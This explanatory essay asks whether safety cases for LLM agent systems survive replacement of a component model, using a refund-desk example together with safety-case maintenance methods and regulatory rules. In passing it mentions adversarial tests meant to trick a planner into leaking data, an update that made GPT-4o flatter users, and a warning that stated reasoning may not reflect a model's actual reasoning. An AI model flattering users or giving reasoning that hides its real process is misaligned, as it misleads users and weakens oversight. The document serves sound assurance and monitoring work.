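# Whether safety assurances for an agent system survive replacement of a component model

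## What a safety assurance rests on and what changes when a model is replaced

An agent system is software in which one or more language models choose actions and carry them out through tools that, for example, look up records, send messages, run programs or move money. Each model with a definite role, such as planning work or reviewing plans, is a component model. Everything around the models is the harness: the written instructions, memory, tool permissions, logs, and ordinary code that checks requested actions. A company can leave its own code unchanged for years, but the models often run on the servers of another company, which updates and withdraws them on its own schedule.

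Replacement means putting a different model, or a new version of the same one, into a component model's role while the rest of the system stays fixed. This can be as simple as changing one name in a configuration file, but it is much harder to tell whether the reasons for trusting the system still hold.

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power set out reasons of this kind in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Arguments break a top-level claim into narrower claims, and evidence supports the claims at the lowest level. Each item of evidence is a single test result, analysis, proof or field record. A worked case for a coding agent, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), also includes warrants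 (what a step of the argument depends on) and defeaters (what could undo a claim). The identity of a model belongs among the warrants. If a safety case contains the line "we tested the reviewer on proposals from this planner", anyone who swaps the planner can see that the tests used a different one. Without that line, the case would look just as sound after the swap as before.

An evidence item carries over if it still supports its claim after the replacement and doesn't need to be produced again. Traditional safety cases could often count on this because, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out, they assume that the product and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the process of change. Model updates, edited prompts and new tools make all of these assumptions harder to rely on.

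### The refund desk

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with an agent system. When a customer writes in, a planner model reads the message and the order record, then proposes to pay a certain sum, refuse, ask for more information, or pass the case to a member of staff. A reviewer model checks the proposal against the shop's policy and approves or blocks it. Approved refunds go to the payment code, an ordinary program with no language model, which rejects any refund above 100 euros unless a human approver has signed it off. An audit log records every proposal, verdict, approval and payment.

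The shop makes four claims about this system:

- **Refund limit:** no refund above 100 euros goes out unless a person has checked and approved it.
- **Privacy:** no customer receives another customer's personal data.
- **Escalation:** a case with signs of fraud reaches a member of staff before any money moves.
- **Logging:** every action the system takes appears in the audit log.

Seven evidence items support them.

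| Evidence item | What the shop did | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the payment code | Sent requests below, at and above 100 euros, with and without a valid approval | Refund limit |
| Permissions review | Checked which tools and records each model can reach, that payments can leave only through the payment code, and that no model can edit the log | Refund limit, privacy, logging |
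| Adversarial tests of the planner | Wrote customer messages meant to trick the planner into leaking data or overlooking fraud | Privacy, escalation |
| Reviewer's catch rate | Counted the share of the planner's faulty proposals that the reviewer blocked | Privacy, escalation |
| End-to-end tests | Ran complete cases from the customer's message to the log entry | All four |
| Study of the human approvers | Measured how often staff spotted a bad refund when they read the planner's summary of the case | Refund limit, escalation |
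| Field monitoring baselines | Recorded the normal rates of refunds, blocks and escalations in live use, so that a departure would stand out | Escalation, logging |

Now suppose that the shop puts a newer model in the planner's role.

### Three statements about the new model

The safety case has to establish that this refund desk still meets its four claims with the new model. That doesn't follow from the new model passing its developer's safety tests, or from it doing its task well. Someone at the shop will probably say that the new model is safer than the old one, but they could mean any of these three things.

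Developers test for harms that a model could cause no matter who uses it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model, OpenAI reports evaluations on disallowed content and a comparison with the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and judged that it was not High in AI self-improvement. These results are useful to someone buying a model, but they don't test whether the model, given this shop's instructions and database, will give one customer's address to another.

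Task performance is closer to the shop's concerns, and easier to mistake for safety. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that a model can rank first on coding benchmarks and still consistently break a financial application's compliance formatting rules. It recommends using benchmarks to choose a model and tests in the company's own domain to decide whether it is ready. But even a good score on the shop's own refund cases does not establish the privacy and escalation claims, because task scores are averages over mostly ordinary requests and those claims concern rare or hostile ones. An agent can also reach the right answer through incorrect steps, as Badagi and colleagues note, and the score then counts a success that may not repeat.

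The statement about the whole system depends on how the parts combine. A little arithmetic shows how far this can depart from the quality of any one model. Let p be the share of runs in which the planner proposes something that would break the privacy claim, and c the share of those proposals that the reviewer blocks. If nothing else stands in the way, the violation rate, meaning the share of runs in which the system breaks the requirement, is

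v = p × (1 − c).

Suppose the old planner errs in 2% of runs and the reviewer catches 95% of its errors, so v is 0.1%. The new planner errs in only 1% of runs, but its errors come in more plausible prose and the reviewer catches only 80% of them. This doubles v to 0.2%, even though the planner errs half as often. The figures are made up, and a real replacement could just as well improve both the planner and the system. The shop couldn't find out which had happened by testing the new planner alone, because c depends on both the planner and the reviewer.

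*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch of decomposition. Classical testing supports claims about a system with evidence about its components and tests of a limited set of interactions, but agent systems often fail because of how the planner, memory, tools and users work together. This account is the paper's own synthesis, and it does not measure how often such failures occur. The paper also reports a survey of 262 papers on validating agent systems, of which 105 deal mainly with behavior and 14 with temporal validity, which covers drift and updates. A single reviewer screened the papers and the count does not measure their quality, but it suggests that few researchers have focused mainly on how long evidence stays valid.

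### How replacements happen

Replacement is easiest to manage when the operator chooses it, perhaps because a new model is cheaper or better at the job. The shop can keep the old model running while it tests the new one, and it can cancel the switch. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare outputs, latency and cost before moving live traffic. This is sensible advice about performance, but a shop could follow it fully and still learn nothing about whether its privacy claim holds for the new model.

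In a forced replacement, the old model becomes unavailable whether or not the operator is ready. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* includes a typical notice. On September 30, 2026, the company told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would retire the model on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Requests to a retired model fail. The notice gave developers 61 days, one more than the 60 Anthropic promises for publicly released models. The model's full name includes the date September 29, 2025, so a safety case built on it from that date would have been usable for about fourteen months. Eight Claude models have retirement dates in 2026, compared with five in 2025.

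OpenAI promises longer notice, at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. An operator would be unwise to plan on the full six months, since OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down on January 14, 2027.

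Intermediaries set their own retirement dates. GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) announced the model's removal from all of Copilot, the company's coding assistant, on June 1, 2026, more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date. GitHub suggested GPT-5.5 as the successor and OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna, so two teams that had built on the same model could end up with different ones. Access can also lapse without a scheduled date. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily limit access to models it rates High or Critical in cybersecurity while it reviews suspicious activity. An operator who has set up a fallback model for such interruptions has arranged a replacement in advance, and needs evidence about the fallback too.

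Providers also sometimes replace a model without telling anyone. In the best-known example, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o markedly more flattering toward users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout.

Outsiders can only estimate how common this is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect changes. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to a hosted model, asked for one token (a word or word fragment) in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighboring windows of 24 samples and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. Over more than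 four months they monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might have expected more stability. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software. The researchers contacted four providers, of which two never answered and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

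In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings throughout. They recorded each response's "system fingerprint", a code by which OpenAI identifies the configuration that served the request. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Even names with a fixed date in them, which developers treat as frozen versions, returned dozens. These codes do not show that OpenAI secretly swapped models dozens of times, because the code can also change with the serving setup and OpenAI does not document its exact meaning. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change on one of the same dated names from June to December 2025, but the two study periods do not overlap, so neither result refutes the other. A customer therefore cannot use the fingerprints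 to confirm that today's model is the one it tested.

A silent change to a hosted model damages a safety case. Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim about a hosted model into two assertions: that some configuration had the property when someone evaluated it, and that requests under the same name still reach that configuration. After a silent change, the shop's adversarial test results for its planner may still be true of the configuration that answered in March, but they no longer describe the one answering customers today, and nothing in the shop's records shows the change.

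Some model switches fall between announced and silent because the rule for them is public, but a classifier determines when it applies. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that requests that automated detectors mistake for risky cybersecurity work may go to the older GPT-5.2. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system may change models for a single message on a sensitive topic.

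### "Test everything again" and "the interface is unchanged"

Badagi and colleagues give nearly the most cautious answer possible. When the model version changes, their monitoring rules require evaluation of all prompts at every layer of the system and block deployment until the component tests return to baseline. They reason that a new model can interpret the same prompts differently. This is a good default where tests are automatic and need few resources.

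As a general answer it has several faults. It spends effort on the payment code, which contains no model and will still reject an unapproved refund of 101 euros. It also requires data that cannot exist yet, since the normal rates of refunds and escalations under the new planner can be measured only once that planner is live. If a model is changed silently, nothing prompts anyone to start testing, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that re-auditing on a fixed schedule is costly and does not show which system is running between audits.

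The more serious fault is that rerunning old tests is not the same as having evidence about a new model. The shop's testers wrote their adversarial messages with the old planner's weaknesses in mind, so a new planner may pass them all and still be weak elsewhere. The new planner might also start settling a 250-euro complaint with three refunds of 80 or 90 euros. Every test of the payment code would still pass because each payment is under the limit, and no person would look at the case.

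The opposite answer is that the rest of the system cannot detect the difference, because the planner's output still has the same form, with an order number, an amount and a reason. Sometimes that premise is false. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a program sets temperature, a parameter that controls randomness, to anything but its default value, and many older programs set it. The error at least makes this kind of failure easy to notice.

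Where the premise is true, the conclusion holds for the payment code but not for the reviewer. The reviewer reads prose, so a planner that explains its proposals differently changes what the reviewer has to judge. The same is true for the human approvers, who work from the planner's summaries. A full contract for the planner would state what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return, so it would have to cover far more than message format. Badagi and colleagues observe that agents that talk to each other in ordinary language have no explicit contracts. The shop measured its reviewer's catch rate on the old planner's mistakes, and no field in the interface records what those mistakes were like.

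## How certified software decides what to verify again after a change

When one part of a system changes, makers of aircraft, reactors and cars usually retest only some of the system. They carry out a change-impact analysis, tracing the change through the system's dependencies to find the claims and evidence it affects, and then repair that part of the safety case.

Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, use a fuel monitor for heavy road vehicles as their example. Running out of fuel is dangerous in such a vehicle because the engine powers the steering and the brakes. The monitor's software has five threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. Its engineers had used a model checker, a tool that searches the states a design can reach, to show that the threads could never block one another or keep running without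 making progress. Suppose the engineers now remove the thread that estimates the fuel level and give its work to the thread that warns the driver. The analysis then takes five steps:

1. Identify the change. The engineers record that version 1.0 of the software architecture has become version 1.1, with one thread fewer and its work in another thread.
2. Trace the dependencies. They look for everything that anyone produced from version 1.0, and find the model checker's results among it.
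3. Mark the affected claims. The new architecture may well be free of endless loops, but the safety case no longer contains any evidence for this.
4. Decide what to do with each evidence item. The engineers can keep it, rerun it, or argue the claim anew from different evidence. Here they only need to run the model checker on the new architecture.
5. Run regression tests, which repeat old tests to see whether anything that worked has broken, and integration tests, which exercise the parts together.

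The later steps depend on accurate tracing. An engineer who overlooks a dependency will keep evidence that no longer applies, and the paperwork will still look complete. The tests at the end may reveal the mistake, but only if one of them happens to cover the overlooked effect.

### What the standards ask for

Safety standards typically require suppliers to analyze the impact of a change and determine what needs reassessment, but offer only general guidance on how to do so, according to *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016). Some do not make clear when the analysis is necessary. The main standards are DO-178C for aviation software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic systems in many industries. The researchers blame poor impact analysis for accidents or near-accidents in practically every field,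 including the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket.

ISO 26262 is more specific about how much evidence a requirement needs. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) explain in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* that safety requirements carry an integrity level from A to D, which determines which testing methods the standard recommends and how strongly. Some unit-testing methods that are optional at level C are in effect compulsory at level D. A change that raises a requirement's integrity level can therefore make new kinds of tests necessary for a part that nobody has modified.

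One example is a car's powered sliding door, which may move only when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or less. A control unit checks the speed before it moves the door, and a separate switch cuts the power above that speed. Because the two safeguards are independent, the standard lets the designers assign a lower integrity level to each. If the designers remove the switch, the control unit has to meet the requirement alone, and its old tests may be too weak for that even though its software hasn't changed. The refund desk's planner and reviewer are a similar pair. If the shop replaces the planner with a model closely related to the reviewer, the two may miss the same errors, and any argument that relied on their independence needs to be checked again.

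The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives more detailed guidance for a software component, such as an operating system or a library, that its developer wants to use in several aircraft systems. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) is advisory and refers to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, but the FAA still lists it as active. For every objective in the standard, the developer of the component has to state four things:

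- whether its own evidence deserves full, partial or no credit toward the objective
- what it assumes about how others will use the component
- which documents show compliance
- what work remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system.

The assumptions can be as narrow as the same source code, compiler type and compiler options. An integrator who departs from an assumption gets no credit for the objective that depends on it. An objective does not earn full credit if the integrator still has any work to do on it, even if the developer has specified that work exactly. The integrator also repeats some checks on the assembled system, including timing and memory analysis, integration tests, robustness tests of the safety features, and analysis of how the components pass data to each other and affect each other's execution. The FAA adds that accepting a component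 on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next.

In the refund desk, the reused component is the reviewer. Its model and instructions stay the same, but a different planner now writes the proposals it reads. A shop that followed the FAA's reasoning would check what the reviewer's catch rate assumed, see that it assumed the old planner, and not count the old rate as evidence for the new system.

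The FAA's approach helps less with the new planner. A developer who wants the FAA to accept a component has to supply the component's requirements, design, source code, test cases, test results and open problem reports, along with an analysis of how its behavior could harm the systems that use it. A shop that rents a model over the internet gets documentation and some published test results. That is too little for the shop to claim credit for most of the developer's work, so it has to produce its own evidence about the planner.

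### Kelly and McDermid's method

Even when engineers know that they must trace a change, the safety case can make this difficult. De la Vara and colleagues note that safety cases typically contain hundreds of references to other documents, which also change over time. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce and found that long prose arguments obscured the indirect effects of a change. Safety case authors often left out assumptions, which their successors then had to work out.

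Kelly and McDermid propose drawing the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram shows claims as goals, evidence items as solutions, and the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller goals as strategies. Context elements record the conditions under which the argument holds, such as an aircraft's operating limits. Lines connect the elements, so an engineer can mark whatever has changed with a cross and follow the lines to the elements this may affect.

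How far the doubt spreads depends on where the cross goes:

- A challenge to a solution puts every goal that relies on it in doubt.
- A challenge to a goal affects the larger claims above it, and also its links to the evidence below it and to its own context.
- A challenge to a context element reaches furthest, because everything beneath the goal that introduces it inherits the same context.

These rules find potential effects and are deliberately pessimistic. An engineer then reviews the marked elements and dismisses those the change doesn't actually affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each dismissal, since a wrong "no impact" decision can hide the consequences of a change.

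This gives whoever writes the safety case a good deal of influence over how much work later replacements require. The planner's identity is a context element. If the shop attaches it to the top claim, making that claim "the refund desk is acceptably safe, given planner X", replacing the planner puts everything in doubt, including the tests of the payment code. If the shop attaches it only to the items that used the planner's output, the payment tests are not put in doubt. If the shop forgets to record it, the diagram won't show that replacing the planner affects anything.

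Once the engineers know what has been damaged, they repair the argument. They can ask whether a weaker requirement or a narrower context of use would be acceptable, or whether they can find more evidence. They then work down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence. If a repair damages something else, they start the process again.

Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's trip system, which has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code had put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Someone then discovers a flaw in the tool that analyzed the code. The analysis no longer supports the 2.7-second figure, but the tests still support the 5-second claim. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, which Kelly and McDermid think is probably best. If the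 new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate one claim, but the rest of the argument would not change.

This repair is easy because the argument has a margin and diverse evidence. Both figures are far below 5 seconds, and a flaw in the analysis tool does not affect times measured with a stopwatch. Kelly and McDermid advise building margins and diverse evidence into a safety case from the start.

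Their diagrams show how evidence supports claims, but not how one evidence item depends on another. If an analysis of component failures supplies the numbers for a later calculation, an engineer has to know that before using the diagram. At the refund desk, the study of the human approvers depends on summaries that the old planner wrote, and the diagram doesn't show this unless the shop has recorded it.

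### Version numbers, thresholds and contracts

Jaradat and Graydon propose a way to record such dependencies. Each evidence item gets an input manifest, which lists everything that went into it and the version of each input. An item is out of date if any input now has a newer version than the one listed. For the approver study, the manifest might list the planner's model, the planner's instructions (version 4) and the approvers' screen (version 2). A program can check these lists automatically and, if the inputs have manifests of their own, can check those too. Programmers have long used the same idea to decide which files to rebuild, but Jaradat and Graydon had neither implemented nor tested it for safety cases.

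Kokaly and colleagues automate more of the tracing. Their algorithm takes the old design, the new design, and links between the design and the safety case. It marks each element of the safety case "revise" if its wording refers to something that changed, "recheck" if it may no longer hold, and "reuse" otherwise. When the sliding door's switch is removed, the algorithm marks the goals that mention the switch "revise". It marks a goal about the control unit "recheck" because the design connects that unit to the switch.

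The algorithm is sound, meaning that it misses no affected element, provided that the links are complete and there is a reliable way to compute which parts of the design a change can reach. To achieve this, it also flags some elements that the change does not affect. The researchers suggest, among other refinements, linking individual names within a claim, rather than the whole claim, to parts of the design. They concede that this may not be feasible where the claims are in natural language.

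Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, adds safety contracts, which pair a component's assumptions with its guarantees, to limit how far the effects of a change spread through a safety case. Jaradat combines the contracts with an analysis that identifies the components most sensitive to a change. The contracts also include thresholds for selected safety requirements, and engineers can compare data from the running system with these thresholds.

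The refund desk's privacy claim shows why thresholds help. In the earlier example, the old planner's error rate p was 2% and the reviewer's catch rate c was 95%, so the violation rate v = p × (1 − c) was 0.1%. If the shop accepts at most 0.15%, the planner's error rate can rise by half, to 3%, before v reaches the limit, but the reviewer's catch rate can fall by only two and a half points, to 92.5%. The shop therefore has more reason to worry about a slightly worse reviewer than about a slightly worse planner.

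For the new planner, with p at 1%, the catch rate c has to be at least 85%. The reviewer caught only 80%, so the replacement fails. The shop can calculate the 85% as soon as it knows p, before anyone has tested the reviewer, and use it to work out how large a test it needs. Live data alone won't provide c, because the shop's records identify the faulty proposals that the reviewer blocked but not those it let through. To measure c, somebody has to assemble a set of proposals already known to be faulty.

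### How engineers do it in practice

De la Vara and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how they analyze the impact of changes on safety evidence. The 97 valid responses came from 28 countries and covered 47 safety standards and 16 application domains, of which aerospace was the most common. Respondents most often did the analysis entirely by hand. None reported a commercial impact-analysis tool that covered every type of evidence, and insufficient tool support was the most frequent complaint.

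Of the 84 people who answered the questions about circumstances, 51% had done such an analysis in most or all projects during a new system's development. For recertification after a modification, 43% had done one in most or all projects and 24% had never done one. Changes to requirements were the most common trigger.

Changes affected the results of manual verification and validation, such as reviews by people, more often than any other evidence. About half of respondents had seen these results affected in most or all projects, while fewer than a third said the same of results from tools. This is a problem for a refund desk, because its evidence from people, the approver study, is also the slowest to produce again.

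The survey recorded what people do but doesn't show how often they get the answer right. The researchers recruited respondents partly through professional groups on LinkedIn, so people with an interest in the subject may be overrepresented. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice*, a longer report by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues on the same survey, found that neither experience nor automation seemed to help much in avoiding the difficulties.

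One senior developer interviewed for *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) found it strange that colleagues attached their impact reports as free text in another company's tool, where nobody could easily manage or interpret the data. Kokaly and colleagues cite a study suggesting that engineers spend 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis and find it easier to trace a change through source code than through requirements, specifications and test cases.

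De la Vara, Nair and colleagues observe in *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards* that companies usually avoid modifying a certified system, because a modification can mean regenerating the entire body of evidence. A company that depends on an outside provider's model can't avoid the change when the provider gives it 61 days' notice that the model will be retired.

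### Two proposals for agents

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to agents and arrive at nearly opposite rules. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) is written for banks, which keep inventories of their statistical models and validate each one before use. It proposes suspending an agent immediately whenever its underlying model changes version. The agent may return only after passing full validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the two higher risk tiers.

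Their reason concerns monitoring. During validation, the bank collects the agent's written reasoning from many runs (at least 500 for the riskiest agents) and converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average of these vectors is the agent's baseline. In live use, the monitor raises an alarm if the average vector of recent reasoning moves too far from the baseline. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently from the start, so the old baseline could cause false alarms or, worse, false confidence.

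Their inventory also records which agents use the output of which others. If an agent fails validation, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through intermediaries. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated this with 17 agents, and one forced failure blocked six others and left ten running. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose reasoning the researchers had shifted and none of the other ten. But the simulation used artificial vectors as the agents' "reasoning" instead of a language model, and the researchers chose the size of the shift. The results show that the rules behave as intended on artificial data, but provide no evidence about what happens when someone replaces a real model.

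The rule has another weakness, which matters for the refund desk. It requires a full validation of the planner, whose model changed, but for the reviewer, which reads the planner's output, it requires only that the planner has passed. The reviewer has its own tests, but no rule requires those tests to include the new planner's proposals. Narayanan and Nagaraj criticize existing bank practice because agents can each pass their own tests and still fail together, but their own rule for version changes does not fully solve that problem.

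Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, start from individual evidence items. They write about reusable agent skills, which are stored scripts, instructions and workflows that an agent uses again in new circumstances, but the model that runs a skill is one of the circumstances they list, so the rule also covers a replacement. Let e be an evidence item and φ the claim it supports. R(e, φ) is the set of premises on which the step from e to φ depends. For each premise r, someone checks whether it still holds in the new context, and the answer, Pres(r), can be true, false or unknown. The item carries over only if it supported the claim in the old context and

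Pres(r) = true for every r in R(e, φ).

A single unknown is enough to prevent the reuse of favorable evidence. But Cho and Gupta do not allow a failed test to be dropped merely because the context has changed, since the failure may still be a reason to doubt the claim. An attack that succeeded against the old planner would therefore remain a possible reason to doubt a safety claim about the new one.

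They illustrate the rule with a hypothetical example. A skill that reconciles invoices has passed 12 checks, three for each of four claims, which are that it stays within its permissions, extracts data from documents correctly, calculates tax correctly, and delivers its audit log. A new version of the tax software then changes how it rounds amounts. Only the three tax checks depend on the old rounding, so the company reruns those three and keeps the other nine results.

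If each check costs k, rerunning everything costs 12k. The selective approach costs 3k + h, where h is the cost of drawing up the list of dependencies and verifying the premises. The saving is

12k − (3k + h) = 9k − h,

which is positive only if h is less than 9k. If a check takes two hours, for example, the company gains nothing unless it can do all the dependency work in under 18 hours. It may also need an end-to-end test, which would cost the same under either approach. Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that an established method with the same list of dependencies might make the same choices.

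The rule fails when the list of premises is incomplete. Cho and Gupta describe a test of a backup routine that checks whether the backup file exists and whether its checksum, a number computed from its contents, is correct. The list of premises covers only these two properties. An upgrade then changes the format in which the database stores its data. Both premises still hold, so the rule keeps the test result, but nobody can restore the database from the backup any more. The list should have included a premise about restoring, and the rule cannot detect that it is missing. The same could happen to the invoices if the new rounding also altered the format of the audit log through some undocumented connection. The company would then keep all nine results even though some of them were worthless.

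When a language model changes, the two proposals differ less than they seem to. The tax software came with a description of what had changed, but a new planner does not come with a list of every behavior that differs from the old one. A premise such as "the planner mentions signs of fraud in its summary" is therefore unknown until somebody tests it, and Cho and Gupta's rule, applied honestly, stops every item that depends on the planner's behavior. It would still keep the tests of the payment code, and it would stop the reviewer's old catch rate if the old planner were on its list of premises. The rule from *Recursive Governance* does neither. SCAFFOLD's rule is the better starting point for the refund desk, provided that the shop treats "unknown" as strictly as Cho and Gupta ask.

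### The refund desk with a new planner

Suppose the shop replaces the planner's model but leaves the instructions, tools, reviewer and payment code unchanged. It might then judge its seven evidence items as follows.

| Evidence item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the payment code | Keep | The testers sent requests straight to the code, so no model took part. The results cover single payments only; the shop needs a new test for refunds split into several smaller ones. |
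| Permissions review | Keep, after comparing the configuration | Access rights belong to the role and its credentials. The shop has to confirm that the new model has the same tools and records, and that customer data does not go to a new provider without a review. |
| Adversarial tests of the planner | Rerun and extend | The results describe the old model. The old messages are still useful, but the testers also need to look for weaknesses peculiar to the new one. |
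| Reviewer's catch rate | Rerun | The reviewer is the same, but the shop measured the rate on the old planner's mistakes. |
| End-to-end tests | Rerun | Every run passes through the planner. The test cases and expected outcomes remain valid because the shop's policy has not changed. |
| Study of the human approvers | Rerun | Staff judged refunds from summaries that the old planner wrote. |
| Field monitoring baselines | Argue anew | The new planner has no live record yet. The shop can launch it on a small share of cases, watch these closely, and build new baselines from them. |

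The shop keeps two items, reruns four, and has to find a different argument for the last. The formula 9k − h counts every check equally, but these checks differ widely in effort. The tests of the payment code probably run in minutes and the permissions review might take a day, while the approver study needs staff, realistic cases and perhaps several weeks. So keeping the two items saves the shop little money. It benefits more from the checks that the analysis adds to its list. A team that only reran its automated tests might forget that its approvers had learned to spot bad refunds in text written by the old model.

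The replacement also affects the four claims unevenly. The payment tests and the permissions review still support the refund limit. The permissions review also still supports the privacy and logging claims, because permissions limit what any planner can do. The escalation claim, that suspicious cases reach a member of staff before money moves, loses all its support. Its five pieces of evidence looked like the diverse evidence that Kelly and McDermid recommend: attacks on the planner, a measurement of the reviewer, complete runs, a study of people and field data. But all five depended on how the old planner handled or described a case.

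A shop that foresees this can give the claim some support that doesn't depend on the planner. For instance, it could write a fixed rule in ordinary code to send any order with a recently changed delivery address to a member of staff. The rule would miss many kinds of fraud, but its tests would still apply after the planner is next replaced.

The shop should compare the configuration first, since a wrong permission could invalidate every later test. The adversarial tests come next, and they also produce faulty proposals for the reviewer to judge. End-to-end tests and the approver study can follow, and a limited launch should wait until those are done. If the shop rewrites the planner's instructions during this work to suit the new model, as may well happen, it has made a second change and must repeat any tests it ran with the old wording. In a forced replacement, all of this has to fit into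 the notice period, so the approver study needs to start early.

### No dependency map inside a model

Almost every verdict in the table treats the planner as a single unit. An engineer who changes ordinary code can usually be more specific, because code has named parts with visible connections. One function calls another, and a tool can list the places that use a changed definition. The fuel monitor's engineers could identify the two threads involved and say what each did.

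A language model's behavior, by contrast, comes from billions of numerical weights set by training, and no table links a group of weights to a requirement such as "recognizes signs of fraud". The old and new planners may come from different companies and share no weights, so comparing them does not produce a list of changed functions. The algorithm of Kokaly and colleagues would treat the planner as one element and mark every claim connected to it for rechecking. Their finer links, which let an engineer revise one name in a claim and keep the rest, cannot be attached to anything inside the model.

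Even if the planner's new model explains its refund decisions in the same way as the old one, the shop cannot assume that the evidence still applies. Narayanan and Nagaraj, who build their monitor on written reasoning, warn that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. They use a large shift in the reasoning as a signal for human review, but do not claim that the absence of a shift proves anything about the model's hidden reasoning.

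The connections between the planner and the rest of the desk are also harder to trace than those in code. The shop knows that approvers read the planner's summaries, but not which property of those summaries helped them notice a bad refund. It could have been the order of the facts, a habit of quoting the customer, or a hesitant tone when the evidence was weak. Under Cho and Gupta's rule, each of these would be a premise of the approver study, and the shop could never be sure that it had listed them all. Measuring the approvers again is simpler and more reliable than trying to complete the list.

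The shop can still give version numbers to the parts outside the models (its instructions, permissions, payment code and approval screens) and record in every evidence item which versions were in use. For each model, the manifest lists only the name and version the provider gives it. If the provider changes a hosted model without changing either, the manifest will still match, the automatic check will flag nothing, and nobody will start the analysis.

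## What regulators require when a model in an approved product changes

When a model in an approved product changes, regulators have to decide whether the existing approval still covers the product. Three sets of rules deal with this for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get certain changes approved in advance. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer rely partly on its assessment of an earlier model.

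None of the three applies to an online shop's refund desk, so the shop could replace its planner without consulting any of these authorities. Applying the rules to the refund desk is still useful because they differ on what a new model puts in doubt.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A device manufacturer must generally file a new marketing submission, an application for permission to sell, when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months could have to file repeatedly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

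The FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. In the 2024 edition the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test.
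- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer fixes in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect each other and the rest of the device. This is a change-impact analysis that the manufacturer carries out before the change exists.

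The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan generally makes its device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The protocol sets out most of the safety work. The FDA wants test data that the developers never used for training or tuning, generally from different sites. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and checks that properties meant to stay the same have not changed. Where applicable, it also tests the entire device, including any hardware the software controls. If a change does not meet its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

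Three kinds of change may be suitable for a plan. A manufacturer can retrain a model on new data of the same type to improve its performance, let the device accept input from other equipment (such as a different make of scanner), or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

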